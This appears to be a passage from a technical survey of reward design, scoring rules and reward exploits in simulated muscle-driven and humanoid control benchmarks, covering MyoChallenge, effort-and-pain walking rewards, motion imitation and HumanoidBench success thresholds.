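| 2 | BioSyn | 60% | 0.1297 |
| 3 | LNSGroup | 61% | 0.8473 |

BioSyn returned slightly fewer balls than LNSGroup but finished above it because its effort was less than a sixth as high. The rule doesn't explain why ActingAI finished above BioSyn. All three teams' scores were within 10% of each other, whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a share of the score, so BioSyn's lower effort should have put it ahead of ActingAI by 0.0009. The organisers recalculated every effort with a common formula before publishing the results, so the original figures may have put ActingAI ahead, or the organisers may have applied the rule differently to first place. Wang and colleagues don't explain the ranking.

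A margin makes statistical sense here because each final score came from 100 trials. If the trials were independent, two equally good controllers with true success rates near 60% would score at least 4 percentage points apart more than half the time. Ranking by success alone would often have ordered these teams by luck.

However, the rule can produce contradictory rankings. For example, three teams could have success rates of 70%, 64% and 58% and efforts of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The 64% team ranks above the 70% team, and the 58% team above the 64% team, because each uses less effort. But the 70% team ranks above the 58% team, because their success rates are too far apart for effort to count. No order satisfies all three comparisons. The organisers could avoid this by comparing each team's success rate with the highest one instead of comparing the teams with each other.

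### What the effort figure measures

Opposing muscles can pull against each other without changing how a joint moves. If the muscles that bend an elbow produce 30 newton-metres and those that straighten it produce 20, the joint turns as it would if the bending muscles produced 10 and the others relaxed. The ball goes to the same place either way, so the success condition gives the same result, but the first case takes much more effort.

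The three teams' methods differed in how easily they allowed this waste. ActingAI's agent chose target positions for the joints, and a fixed controller converted them into muscle signals. BioSyn's network grouped muscles that work together. LNSGroup's agent controlled every muscle separately, and Wang and colleagues attribute its high effort to that freedom. None of the three teams lists an effort penalty in its training reward, so the agents had no direct incentive to learn to save effort, and the tie-breaker rewarded the design of their controllers instead.

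The published effort figures may not all follow the formula. The soccer winner's effort is 1.3174, but an average of squared activations can't exceed 1 if every activation lies between 0 and 1. The environment converts the agent's commands to that range, so the organisers probably calculated this figure in some other way. If the table tennis figures do follow the formula, LNSGroup's 0.8473 corresponds to a typical activation of about 92%, close to tensing every muscle fully throughout the rally, while ActingAI's figure corresponds to about 36%.

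The formula also counts all muscles equally, regardless of size. The torso has 210 of the soccer body's 290 muscles, so fully tensing every leg muscle and relaxing the torso would give an effort of only 0.28, while the reverse would give 0.72. The measured effort of a penalty kick therefore depends more on the back and abdomen than on the legs.

In table tennis, motors rather than muscles moved the pelvis. A controller could save muscle effort by sliding the pelvis towards the ball instead of reaching for it, while a person would need leg muscles to do the same. A better effort formula could not close this gap in the body model. Nobody has reported a controller that exploited it deliberately.

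Low effort is not the same as natural movement either, as NNAISENSE's one-legged Jumper had shown in 2018.

### From one penalty to many

The organisers kept the conditions nearly constant in the first phase and varied them in the second. They also made the final evaluation harder than the version contestants practised on. The table shows the main changes in the soccer track.

| Condition | Phase 1 | Phase 2 practice | Final evaluation |
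|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways starting position | fixed | up to 1 m off centre | up to 2.5 m off centre |
| Random change to each joint angle | none | up to 0.02 radians | up to 0.03 radians |
| Trials with a stationary goalkeeper | 100% | 60% | 10% |
| Trials with a randomly moving goalkeeper | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Trials with a goalkeeper that tracks the ball | 0% | 10% | 45% |
| Goalkeeper's speed when moving | n/a | 1 to 5 m/s | 3.5 to 5.5 m/s |
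| Time limit | 20 s | 10 s | 10 s |

The soccer winner, Servette MyoClub, scored 100% in phase 1 and 32% in phase 2. In table tennis, ActingAI went from 100% to 64%. *MyoChallenge 2022* (2023) had already reported a significant drop between phases in the hand competition.

A perfect phase 1 score in soccer was weak evidence of skill. If a deterministic controller faces exactly the same trial 100 times, it succeeds every time or never, which is consistent with the 100% and 0% scored by the two listed soccer teams. One well-timed sequence of muscle signals could have earned the perfect score, even if it would have missed from half a metre to one side.

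The phase 2 scores are more informative, but they don't show which change caused the drop, because the organisers altered the starting position, the joint angles, the goalkeeper and the time limit together. The organisers also note that the table tennis body could not necessarily return every ball in phase 2, so the highest possible score may be below 100%, by an unknown amount.

In 55% of the final soccer trials, the goalkeeper did not track the ball, so a controller could reach 32% without ever scoring against a goalkeeper that did. Servette MyoClub reports that its controller scored against all three types of goalkeeper, but the published score isn't broken down by type.

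### Scoring without an athlete's kick

Servette MyoClub started with a controller that Simos, Chiappa and Mathis (2025), in *KINESIS*, had trained to imitate 1.8 hours of recorded human walking, turning and running. They rewarded the controller for closely matching the recorded positions and velocities and for staying upright, and they penalized energy use because infinitely many patterns of muscle activation can produce the same motion.

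The team then trained the controller to walk to a target and finally to kick. The reward for kicking was the ball's forward speed, as long as the ball travelled within 45 degrees of the goal direction. An agent trained from scratch with the same reward failed completely, because it had to learn to balance, walk and kick at the same time.

This first controller scored in about 25% of trials under the competition's evaluation settings. The team then trained a second controller to copy the first one's muscle signals while using the competition's observations, and it scored in 34%. Further reinforcement learning substantially reduced the energy used but left the success rate at about 34%. The controller couldn't aim away from the goalkeeper because it did not use the goalkeeper's position, although the organisers list that among the available observations. Its angled shots came partly from the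 varied starting positions.

Wang and colleagues note that the simulated kicks lack the speed and precise aim of elite players. They partly blame the training reward, which encouraged ball speed but not the sequence in which a player's hip, knee and foot accelerate. They also mention that a player's muscles and tendons stretch before they shorten, which adds power to a kick. The simulated body's tendons cannot stretch, so no reward could make it reproduce this fully.

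The task was to score, and the body did so by walking up to the ball and kicking it, so the weaker kicks were not an exploit. But the success condition, as the organisers state it, doesn't depend on how the body strikes the ball or whether it stays on its feet afterwards. A body that stumbled into the ball and fell over would get full credit if the ball rolled in. Servette MyoClub itself chose to end training episodes when the body lost its balance, and any resemblance to human walking came from the recordings the team used, not from the ranking.

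The muscle-effort tie-breaker could not make up for this. It never applied in phase 2 because only one soccer team achieved a ranked score. Even with more teams, it would have favoured a gentle kick over a powerful one whenever both scored about equally often.

A harder test can indirectly require better movement. The goal is 7.32 metres wide, so a goalkeeper that starts in the middle and moves at 3.5 to 5.5 metres per second needs between 0.7 and 1 second to reach a post. From the usual penalty distance of 11 metres, a shot aimed at the corner would have to average roughly 10 to 17 metres per second to beat the goalkeeper. If every goalkeeper tracked the ball, slow shots would probably fail, so the test would select for power and aim, but still not for human technique.

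The organisers could instead compare the controller's muscle signals with those of people. Simos and colleagues did this for walking, using electrical recordings from the leg muscles of several people, and found that the simulated and recorded signals correlated well. Neither the success rate nor the effort figure measures this similarity. The comparison is harder to make for sport, because researchers have rarely managed to measure how athletes coordinate their muscles during fast movements. Simulating those movements was one of the organisers' reasons for holding the competition.

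Training time also limited what teams could try. Despite MuJoCo's speed, the winning soccer controller took about 14 days to train and the winning table tennis controller took 51 hours. MyoSuite 3, released in 2026, runs thousands of simulations at once on a graphics processor and keeps chase tag, the prosthetic leg and the penalty kick as standard tasks. It also changed the observations in 55 environments and corrected how some episodes start. Its developers warn that older controllers may need retraining, and researchers comparing new scores with earlier ones will need to state which version they used.

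## Experiments with effort and pain costs in muscle-driven walking

In MyoChallenge, muscle effort mattered only when the organisers ranked finished controllers. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, made effort part of the training reward and added a penalty for "pain", meaning mechanical loads that might injure a person. They wanted to know whether such penalties would produce a human-like walk without recorded motion to copy. Their study is the clearest test of that idea because they used the same reward for four bodies and also trained agents with parts of it removed.

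### The three parts of the reward

The reward for each step is

reward = speed − effort − pain

The speed term is exp(−(v − 1.2)²) when the forward speed v is below 1.2 metres per second, and 1 at any higher speed. People use close to the least energy per metre when they walk at about this speed. A body that stands still gets 24% of the maximum per step, compared with 84% in the 2018 OpenSim competition. Walking faster than the target adds no reward and takes more muscle activity, and Schumacher and colleagues found that the effort cost was enough to keep agents from speeding up.

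The effort term is

effort = α × Σ aᵢ³ + 0.097 × (average squared change in muscle signal) + 1.579 × N

where aᵢ is the activation of muscle i and N is the number of muscles with an activation above 0.15. Cubing makes high activations very expensive. One muscle at 50% costs as much as 125 muscles at 10%, so the agent saves effort by sharing work between muscles. The second part discourages jerky signals. The third discourages opposing muscles from pulling against each other, which people do little of when they walk. As printed, the formula charges more for one active muscle than the speed term can ever earn, so the code probably uses the share of muscles that are active instead of their number. The experimenters also capped every muscle signal at half its maximum.

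The pain term is

pain = 0.131 × Σ τⱼ + 0.073 × max(0, F/W − 1.2)

Here τⱼ is the torque resisting joint j when it bends or straightens past its limit, F is the vertical force on the feet and W is the body's weight. The second part applies only when F exceeds 1.2W. Both parts should be close to zero in a natural walk, so they penalise abnormal gaits without distorting normal ones.

### Raising the effort weight as the agent improves

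The weight α changes during training. When the experimenters set it high from the start, training collapsed. They suspect that the agent learned to keep its muscles relaxed before it had discovered that walking earned any reward. They therefore start α at 0 and adjust it after every episode:

1. They update a running average of the speed return, giving the latest episode a weight of 20%.
2. If the average has been above 1,000 for some time, they raise α by a small amount, initially 0.0009.
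3. If the average has only recently passed 1,000, they leave α alone and make future adjustments 10% smaller.
4. If the average is below 1,000, they lower α.

(The journal version, Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*, prints a plus sign in the last case, but its text describes a decrease.)

The third rule slows the process each time the agent relapses. A second running average tracks how consistently the agent has been above the threshold, and after a long lapse this average takes four good episodes to recover. The adjustment shrinks with each of those episodes, so one recovery reduces it to about 66% of its previous size, and ten would reduce it to about 1.5% of its original size. Agents with simple bodies needed few of these corrections, but those with complex bodies lost the ability to walk many times before α was rising slowly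 enough for them to adapt.

The threshold depends only on the speed return, so an agent cannot pass it by relaxing its muscles. Because the learning algorithm reuses steps stored earlier in training, when α was different, the experimenters recalculated the effort cost of each reused step with the current α.

### Locked knees and colliding legs

Penalising effort created a new exploit in which agents saved muscle activity by locking the knee against its joint limit. The reward penalised muscle force but not force from the joint limit. The physics engine was working correctly, since a joint limit in these models represents ligaments and other soft tissue that resist overstretching. The joint-limit part of the pain term corrects the reward by penalising the torque from the limit. A penalty based on the joint's angle instead did not improve the gait. The 2017 OpenSim organisers had penalised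 ligament forces for much the same reason, but with a weight too small to make a difference.

A second exploit appeared when Schumacher and colleagues trained the bodies to run as fast as possible. For this task they replaced the speed term with v itself and removed the effort cost and the cap on muscle signals. The agents often crossed their legs and struck them against each other, so they hopped instead of running. This was possible because these models, unlike the 2018 OpenSim model, simulated contact between the legs.

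The experimenters responded with a cost for contact between body parts:

contact cost = 10 × min(C, 100) / 100

where C is the sum of all contact forces that don't involve the ground. A body running at 5 metres per second earns 5 points per step, so a step with a contact force of 100 or more loses twice what it earns. The limit of 100 keeps a single enormous force from destabilising training. When they tried penalising contact between limbs in the walking task, it brought no improvement.

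With this cost, the four bodies reached top speeds of 5.0 to 6.5 metres per second. They still bent their knees less than human runners do, and the torso of one body, MyoLeg, swung strongly from side to side.

Schumacher and colleagues also trained walking agents with parts of the reward removed, using ten random seeds for each version. The full reward gave the closest match with human data and the lowest muscle activity. Agents rewarded for speed alone had the least human gaits. Adding pain costs without effort costs gave better gaits, which suggests that pain costs help even on their own. However, no version kept the effort costs and removed only the pain costs, the combination that led to locked knees. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much the joint-limit penalty achieved by itself.

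### Results for four bodies

Three of the bodies ran in Hyfydy, a physics engine for biomechanics that resembles OpenSim but is faster. The fourth was MyoSuite's MyoLeg, which runs in MuJoCo. The table also includes a reflex controller, which uses fixed rules to compute muscle signals from the muscles' stretch and force. "Match" is the share of the gait cycle in which the simulated body's movements fall within the human range.

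| Body and controller | Muscles | Match | Average distance on uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0918, reflex controller | 18 | 0.68 | 2.5 m |
| H0918, learned | 18 | 0.67 | 10.4 m |
| H1622, learned | 22 | 0.73 | 5.6 m |
| H2190, learned | 90 | 0.50 | 10.6 m |
| MyoLeg, learned | 80 | 0.43 | not tested |

H0918 moves only in a vertical plane, while the others move in three dimensions. The same reward and weights produced a recognisable walk in all four, which is evidence that each body doesn't need its own carefully tuned reward. An earlier version of the same learning method, without these costs, had produced gaits with excessively bent joints and opposing muscles that pulled hard against each other.

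The two bodies with the most muscles walked less like people. H2190 bent its knees too little. MyoLeg's torso swayed from side to side, and the force under its feet lacked the two peaks of human walking, one as the foot takes the body's weight and one as it pushes off. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that Hyfydy's stretchy tendons, softer contacts and self-adjusting time step may explain why H2190 looked more natural than MyoLeg. That is plausible, but the two bodies also have different muscle paths and feet, which could account for the difference instead of the engine.

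The agents had trained only on flat ground and were then tested on uneven ground made of ten one-metre tiles with random slopes of up to 5 degrees. On H0918, the learned controller went about four times as far as the reflex controller, although the two matched human walking almost equally well. H1622 had the closest match to human walking but covered only about half the course, so a walk that looks human on flat ground isn't necessarily stable on uneven ground.

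### What the match with human data measures

Schumacher and colleagues calculate the match by dividing a walk into gait cycles and averaging the joint angles over all cycles and both legs. They then compare the average hip, knee and ankle curves with a band taken from human recordings. A match of 0.73 means the simulated curves lie inside the band for 73% of the cycle.

The meaning of that figure depends on the band, which the journal version describes in two ways. Its main text gives a band of one standard deviation around the human average. If joint angles are normally distributed across people, about 68% of people are inside this band at any moment, so real people would score about 0.68 on average, slightly below H1622. The methods section instead describes a band from the lowest to the highest human value. Everyone who was recorded would then score 1, and 0.73 would be much less impressive.

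The match also doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that a knee can score 0 if it follows the human pattern perfectly but always bends slightly too far. Averaging the two legs can hide a limp if one knee bends too much and the other too little. The measure also excludes the torso, so MyoLeg's swaying didn't directly lower its score.

The figures in the table are also best cases. The experimenters used the match to human data both to choose the reward's weights and to pick the most human-like controller from each body's ten training runs. No agent saw human data during training, but this selection makes the published gaits look more human than those from a typical run.

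In *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a score that falls further as a curve moves away from the human band. A curve that stays outside the band by only a tenth of the band's width scores 90 out of 100 instead of 0. They score the vertical force under the feet separately. The table gives their results for a planar body with 18 muscles and a target speed of 1.2 metres per second.

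| Controller | Joint angles | Ground force |
|---|---|---|
| Learned control of every muscle | 75.6 | 21.5 |
| The same with DEP-RL, Schumacher and colleagues' exploration method | 40.8 | 0.0 |
| Learned adjustment of a reflex controller | 92.3 | 89.1 |

The first controller's joint angles looked fairly human, but its feet met the ground quite differently from a person's. The best controller learned to adjust four settings of a reflex controller, each by up to 50%. Its reward kept penalties for joint-limit torque, hard landings and active muscles, but had no adaptive effort weight. Much of the controller's human-like gait probably came from the reflexes, which leave the agent far fewer ways to walk.

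### Why minimising energy was not enough

*Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* (McAllister, Chen and Selinger, 2025) reviews experiments that measured people's energy use as they changed their speed, step rate or step width. On level ground, people prefer values close to those that use the least energy. One might therefore expect a reward for saving energy to produce a human gait.

Schumacher and colleagues tried one reward that penalised metabolic energy, the energy that muscles consume, and another that penalised the cost of transport, the energy used per unit of distance. Some agents trained with these rewards used little muscle activity, but their joint movements were further from human data than those of agents trained with the adaptive effort cost. The researchers conjecture that saving energy is too weak an incentive to produce a human-like gait when the learning algorithm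 is as flexible as theirs.

This needn't contradict the human experiments. Those experiments vary one feature of an ordinary walk at a time, so they show that it uses less energy than similar ones. A learning agent can also find gaits that no participant would try, and some of them may use little energy in a simulated body whose muscles and tendons differ from ours. Schumacher and colleagues also don't say whether they raised the weight on energy gradually, as they did for effort. If they kept it fixed, that could account for some of the difference.

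People may also try to spare their muscles when they walk, as well as save energy. McDonald, Cusumano and colleagues (2022), in *Humans trade off whole-body energy cost to avoid overburdening muscles while walking*, had ten people choose between walking in a crouch on a level treadmill and walking upright on a slope. Crouching puts a heavy load on the thigh muscles, but it can take less energy than climbing. On the steepest slope they still preferred to crouching, seven participants used an average of 19% more metabolic power than in the crouch, but their average squared muscle activation was lower. All seven switched to the crouch on steeper slopes, so energy still seemed to matter to them.

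This result supports a cost that rises steeply with the activation of any one muscle, as the cubed term does. But few people ever choose between walking in a crouch and walking up a steep hill, so the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary walking.

Researchers who simulate walking by other methods also combine several costs. *Rapid predictive simulations with complex musculoskeletal models* (2019) tested combinations of metabolic energy, muscle activity, joint acceleration, passive joint torque and arm effort to find a formula that would predict healthy walking. The passive-torque cost resembles Schumacher and colleagues' penalty for joint limits. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* (2026), Yuan, Wolf and colleagues trained a simulated person and a powered hip brace together to reduce metabolic energy, but still added three terms to the person's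 reward to regulate the gait.

### Copying recorded human motion

Researchers can avoid searching for the right costs by rewarding the agent for moving like a recorded person. A locked knee or a hop then loses reward because it differs from the recording, even if it saves effort. In *Exciting Action*, Geiß, Al-Hafez and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to distinguish simulated from recorded motion, and rewarded the agent for motion that the network classified as recorded. From only a few recordings, the agent learned natural-looking walking and running in a body with 92 muscles.

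Similar joint movements can come from quite different muscle activity. Simos and colleagues compared their imitation-trained controllers with two methods that learn to walk without recordings, one of them DEP-RL. The imitation controllers' joint angles were only slightly closer to those of people, but their muscle signals were much closer. The comparison also helped expose a fault in a body model with added abdominal muscles. Its muscle signals were less human than those of the simpler version, and collaborators later found that its upper body was unrealistically heavy.

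Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic*, trained a simulated body with 416 muscles on hundreds of recorded motions. During walking, its joint angles had an average correlation of 0.90 with human data. Correlation measures whether two curves rise and fall together, so it would not detect a knee that is always 15 degrees too bent, an error that would greatly reduce the match as Schumacher and colleagues measured it. Li and colleagues also compared the body's muscle activity with human recordings and concluded that copying joint movements alone does not ensure realistic muscle use.

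Imitation also depends on the quality of the recordings. The recorded person and the simulated body have different proportions, so researchers must first adapt the motion to the simulated body, a step called retargeting. One of the two retargeting methods that Li and colleagues tested often produced poses beyond the body's joint limits, and agents trained on those motions made much larger errors. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) warns that reference motions in which the feet slide or sink into the ground can severely impair learning, because the agent has to compensate for physically impossible targets.

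A motion that looks plausible may still be hard for simulated muscles to reproduce. In *Burden, Bounty, or Bliss?*, Kong and Oishi (2026) adjusted recorded motions within strict anatomical and contact limits before training a body with 700 muscles. They also changed how the agent explored. Together, these changes reduced joint position error by 44%.

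## HumanoidBench: whole-body tasks with success thresholds

A success threshold, like Gym's 3,800 points for the Hopper, is simpler to apply than a comparison with recordings of human gait, which takes data and careful measurement. *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets such a threshold for every task in a collection built around a real humanoid robot. Of the 27 tasks, 12 involve locomotion, such as walking, climbing stairs and running over hurdles, and 15 involve manipulation, such as opening a door or throwing a basketball. Some tasks have an easier and a harder version, which brings the total to 31.

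### A real robot with shortened hands

The main robot is the Unitree H1, a full-size humanoid, with a dexterous Shadow Hand on each arm. The developers adapted Unitree's model of the H1 and took the hands from MuJoCo Menagerie. The H1 has 19 actuators and each hand has 21, so the agent sets 61 target joint positions at every step. Sferrazza and colleagues found position control more stable than torque control, and it let the agent act less often. The agent acts 50 times a second, so an episode of 1,000 steps lasts 20 seconds.

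The developers removed the bulky forearms of the Shadow Hands to give the robot more human proportions. They call this unrealistic, but expect manufacturers to build slimmer hands in future. On a real Shadow Hand, the forearm houses the motors that move the fingers, so the simulated hands keep their strength without the motors' weight. This probably matters more for lifting and throwing than for walking, although lighter arms are also easier to swing for balance.

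### What 700 points for walking means

The reward for each step of the walking task is

reward = height × upright × effort × speed

Upright and effort work much as they do for the Control Suite's humanoid. The other two terms use the same tolerance function:

- Height is 1 when the head is at least 1.65 metres above the ground, with a margin of 0.4125 metres.
- Speed is 1 at a forward speed of 1 metre per second or more, with a margin of 1 metre per second.

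The episode ends after 1,000 steps or when the pelvis drops below 0.2 metres. The threshold is 700, out of a possible 1,000.

The published formulas give bounds and margins but not the shape of the curve along which each reward term decreases outside its bounds. The table assumes the shapes used for the Control Suite's humanoid, which are Gaussian for head height and linear for speed. It leaves out the effort term.

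| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Stands still for 20 seconds | 0 |
| Walks upright at 0.7 m/s for 20 seconds | 700 |
| Walks upright at 1 m/s for 14 seconds, then falls | 700 |
| Walks at 1 m/s for 20 seconds with its head 16 cm too low | 700 |
| Sprints upright at 5 m/s for 20 seconds | 1,000 |

If the speed term were Gaussian too, with a value of 0.1 at the margin, a robot could reach the success threshold at 0.61 metres per second, and standing still would earn 100 points. With the linear speed term, a robot that used enough effort to lower its effort term to the minimum of 0.8 would need to move at 0.875 metres per second.

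A slow walk, a walk that ends in a fall and a walk with bent knees can thus all just reach the threshold. A robot that walks perfectly in seven out of ten episodes and collapses at once in the other three also averages about 700. Sferrazza and colleagues say that their thresholds "qualitatively indicate task success", which is a fair description, since the difference between 690 and 710 doesn't clearly separate failure from success.

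The reward also differs from the stated objective, which is to keep the speed close to 1 metre per second. The speed term has no upper bound, so a robot that sprints still gets full marks on the walking task. The paper defines speed inconsistently, along a fixed direction in the world in its task list but along the robot's own forward axis in its appendix. The first definition would let the robot turn round and walk backwards, and the second would let it walk in circles.

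### Running over hurdles

The hurdle task multiplies the same posture and effort terms by a speed term that reaches 1 at 5 metres per second, and by a collision factor:

reward = height × upright × effort × speed × collision

The collision factor is 0.1 on any step when the robot touches a hurdle and 1 otherwise. The threshold is again 700. The appendix lists only the 1,000-step limit as a termination condition, although the paper's account of failed runs implies that an episode can also end after a collision.

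With a linear speed term and no loss for effort, a robot just reaches the 700-point threshold by running upright at 3.5 metres per second for 20 seconds, covering 70 metres without touching anything. At the full 5 metres per second, it could touch hurdles on a third of its steps and still reach the threshold, but only if the collisions didn't slow it down. Even if it kept up that speed in constant contact, it would score only 100 points. Running through the hurdles is therefore a poor strategy, and the threshold is far harder to reach than the one for walking.

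### Thresholds that are too low or oddly placed

In the crawling task, the robot should pass through a tunnel at about 1 metre per second. Inside the tunnel its reward is

0.1 × effort + 0.25 × height + 0.25 × orientation + 0.4 × speed

Because the terms are added together, a robot that holds the right crawling pose without moving earns up to 600 points. With a linear speed term, creeping forward at 0.25 metres per second brings it to the threshold of 700. It travels 5 metres in the time a robot at the intended speed would travel 20.

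The reaching task has a different scale. The robot receives up to 5 points per step for keeping its pelvis upright, another 5 when its left hand is within a metre of the target, and another 10 when the hand is within 5 centimetres. A robot that stands near the target without touching it earns about 10,000 points. To reach the 12,000 threshold, it must also hold its hand on the target for about a fifth of the episode. The two best baselines' highest training returns averaged 9,832 and 9,728, about what a robot would earn by standing near the target and hardly ever touching it.

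In the basketball task, a robot can make a quick, accurate shot and still miss the success threshold. It earns at most 1 point per step until the ball goes in, which earns 1,000 points and ends the episode. The threshold is 1,200, so the robot must spend at least 200 steps, or four seconds, before scoring. In the package task, delivering the box also earns 1,000 points and ends the episode, but the threshold is 1,500. The robot could reach that only by first holding the box close to its destination for several seconds. A designer could fix these faults in the evaluation by counting baskets and deliveries, without changing the reward.

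### The 2024 baselines

Sferrazza and colleagues trained each algorithm for about 48 hours per run. In that time, SAC completed 10 million steps, as did DreamerV3, which learns a model of the task and trains inside it. TD-MPC2 completed only 2 million. The table gives average returns over three runs for some of the tasks.

| Task | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SAC | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 879 | 957 | 330 | 700 |
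| Walk | 800 | 782 | 32 | 700 |
| Stand | 623 | 809 | 208 | 800 |
| Pole (walk between thin poles) | 658 | 226 | 46 | 700 |
| Run | 634 | 93 | 5 | 700 |
| Stair | 131 | 70 | 14 | 700 |
| Hurdle | 126 | 46 | 13 | 700 |
| Balance on a board, hard version | 46 | 48 | 43 | 800 |
| High bar | 9 | 0.3 | 9 | 750 |
| Basketball | 19 | 42 | 22 | 1,200 |

Across all 31 versions, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 each passed three thresholds and SAC passed none. PPO, a popular algorithm that usually needs thousands of parallel simulations, scored very low on walking when the developers ran it with only four.

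The hands cause much of the difficulty, even in tasks that don't need them. The walking robot learned much faster when the developers removed its hands. It also learned faster when they kept the hands but fixed the hand commands at zero, so the extra actuators do more harm than the extra weight or observations.

For two manipulation tasks, HumanoidBench split the work between two policies. One chose points for the hands to reach, and the other moved the hands there. The reaching policy had been trained beforehand on a simplified body that could be simulated quickly on graphics processors. This split worked very well for pushing a box across a table. It helped less with the package, which the robot struggled to lift because the reaching policy had never been trained to lift.

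### Exploit or failed exploration?

On the hurdle course, the robot learned to run at the expected speed but not to jump. It ran into the hurdle in a pose that kept it upright, so the episode continued. DreamerV3's average of 126 points is about what the robot would earn from two and a half seconds of running at full speed, which is consistent with this behavior. On the high bar, the robot held on, since letting go would end the episode, but failed to swing its body up.

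Leaning motionless against a hurdle and hanging straight down from the high bar both score low, so neither is an exploit. The leaning robot earns nothing if the speed term is linear, and about 10 points in a whole episode if it is Gaussian. The high bar's reward multiplies terms for an upside-down torso, the height of the feet and effort. A robot that hangs straight down is as far as possible from the required orientation, so its torso term is 0 or close to it.

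In both tasks the intended behaviour would earn far more reward than what the robot did, but the agent never found it. Sferrazza and colleagues call jumping a hard exploration problem and blame short planning horizons for the failure on the bar. The termination rule may contribute, because a clumsy attempt to swing can lose the grip and end the episode. The upside-down HalfCheetah was a similar case. Penalising the robot for hanging motionless wouldn't teach it to swing.

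The door task combines the two problems. Its reward is a sum, so a robot that stands upright with a hand near the door and turns the latch earns about 200 points from the easier parts without opening the door. DreamerV3 averaged 213 and TD-MPC2 averaged 275, against a threshold of 600. The developers report that the robot learned to turn the latch but struggled to step back while pulling.

### Later methods

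Many later papers use the robot without hands, so their scores come from an easier benchmark. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses both versions, with 29 tasks with hands and 13 without. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* explains that the hands are a distraction because information about them matters little for running or walking.

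In SimBa, Lee and colleagues changed only SAC's network and trained the agent for 2 million steps per task. The agent matched or beat the best earlier methods across HumanoidBench and two other suites. However, Lee and colleagues summarised the HumanoidBench results as an average return across tasks, which doesn't show how many success thresholds the robot passed.

Individual scores are more revealing. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which presents SimBa's successor SimbaV2, reports these averages for the robot without hands after a million steps:

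| Task | SimbaV2 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 946 | 700 |
| Balance, simple version | 723 | 800 |
| Balance, hard version | 143 | 800 |
| Reach | 3,850 | 12,000 |

SimbaV2 also applied each action twice in a row, which halves the number of decisions per second. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) considered this unusual for position control and removed the repetition when they tested SimbaV2 on the robot with hands.

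Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TDMPBC*, kept the robot's hands and made one addition to TD-MPC2, which was to have the agent also imitate its own most successful episodes. After 2 million steps, the agent had passed the thresholds on eight of the 14 locomotion tasks. The paper reports that unmodified TD-MPC2 passed only the crawling threshold, although its average scores in the benchmark's own table exceed three thresholds.

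They also show how strongly the return depends on staying up. A running policy averaged 22 points after 100,000 training steps and 271 after 300,000, but the robot's posture, measured over the steps it completed, changed far less. A fallen H1 almost never gets up, so a small improvement in balance lets it collect rewards for many more steps. A return well below the threshold may therefore come from a robot that performed the task well but soon fell, or from one that performed it badly for longer.

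Seo and colleagues' FastTD3 made training much quicker by using many parallel simulations and very large batches of data. It solved a range of tasks in under three hours on one graphics processor. *FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept that set-up but let the agent concentrate its random exploration on joints that matter little to the task. On 25 tasks with hands, it often equalled or beat FastTD3, and its return on the hard balancing task was 3.5 times as high. Each method trained on that task for 32 million steps, with 250,000 in each of 128 simulations. DreamerV3 trained for 10 million steps in 2024 and SimbaV2 for 1 million, so part of the progress comes from more simulated practice.

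### How the robot earned the high scores

Some of the newer agents do earn high returns in unintended ways. In the window task, the robot should grip a wiping tool and move it up and down the glass. Zhuang and colleagues' robot never learned to use its fingers well and pressed the tool against the window with its arms instead. They acknowledge that it scored highly but "does not perform the task as expected". The reward depends on the distance between the hands and the tool, the tool's vertical speed and its contact with the window. No term requires a grip, so this robot did exploit its reward, unlike the one that clung to the high bar.

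The pole task is a less clear case. The robot has to walk through a dense group of thin poles without touching them. The agent from Zhuang and colleagues avoided most of the poles by following a side wall, which they praise as a clever strategy that closely resembles human behaviour. The robot did get through, and the published reward penalises contact with poles but not with the wall. Still, a high score no longer shows that the robot can steer between obstacles. To test steering, the designers could place poles along the wall or penalise contact with it. The threshold is also low, since standing still in the open earns up to 500 of the 700 points required.

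FastDSAC's robot plays basketball by letting the ball bounce off its torso. The task is to catch the ball and throw it, but the reward moves from the catching stage to the throwing stage as soon as the ball hits anything. Xue and colleagues report consistent returns of about 1,030, which must include the 1,000 points for a basket because the other rewards can't add up to more than 500. Only about 30 points came from those other rewards, which suggests that the robot scored almost at once. FastTD3's robot tried to use its hands, often lost its balance and averaged about 500. Xue and colleagues conclude that the strategy with the highest return need not be the one people intended. Both robots fall short of the benchmark's success threshold of 1,200, although FastDSAC's robot puts the ball in the basket.

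Whether a behaviour is an exploit can also depend on who states the goal. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wrote their own instructions for the package task, telling the robot to stand behind the box, keep contact and push it gently to the target. They tested Eureka, a program in which a language model writes reward code and revises it using numerical results. Eureka's robot threw the box. This breaks their instructions but satisfies the original task, which requires only that the box reach its destination and even rewards the robot for raising it.

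The robot followed instructions more closely when a model reviewed videos of it before revising the reward. On four HumanoidBench tasks, this approach and the one it was compared with had similar success rates, and the difference appeared only when another model rated videos of the finished behaviour. A model's ratings are weaker evidence than measurements of contact or force, but the success rate couldn't have distinguished a push from a throw.

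There is less evidence about the ordinary walking and running gaits that pass the thresholds. The clearest report of unnatural arm motion comes from a different suite, MuJoCo Playground, where Seo and colleagues trained the smaller Unitree G1. With a reward previously tuned for PPO, PPO produced a natural walk, while FastTD3 produced a gait with arm movements too abrupt for a real robot. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth gait but made PPO's robot walk too slowly. Seo and colleagues suggest that episode return "may not capture the practical usefulness of learned policies".

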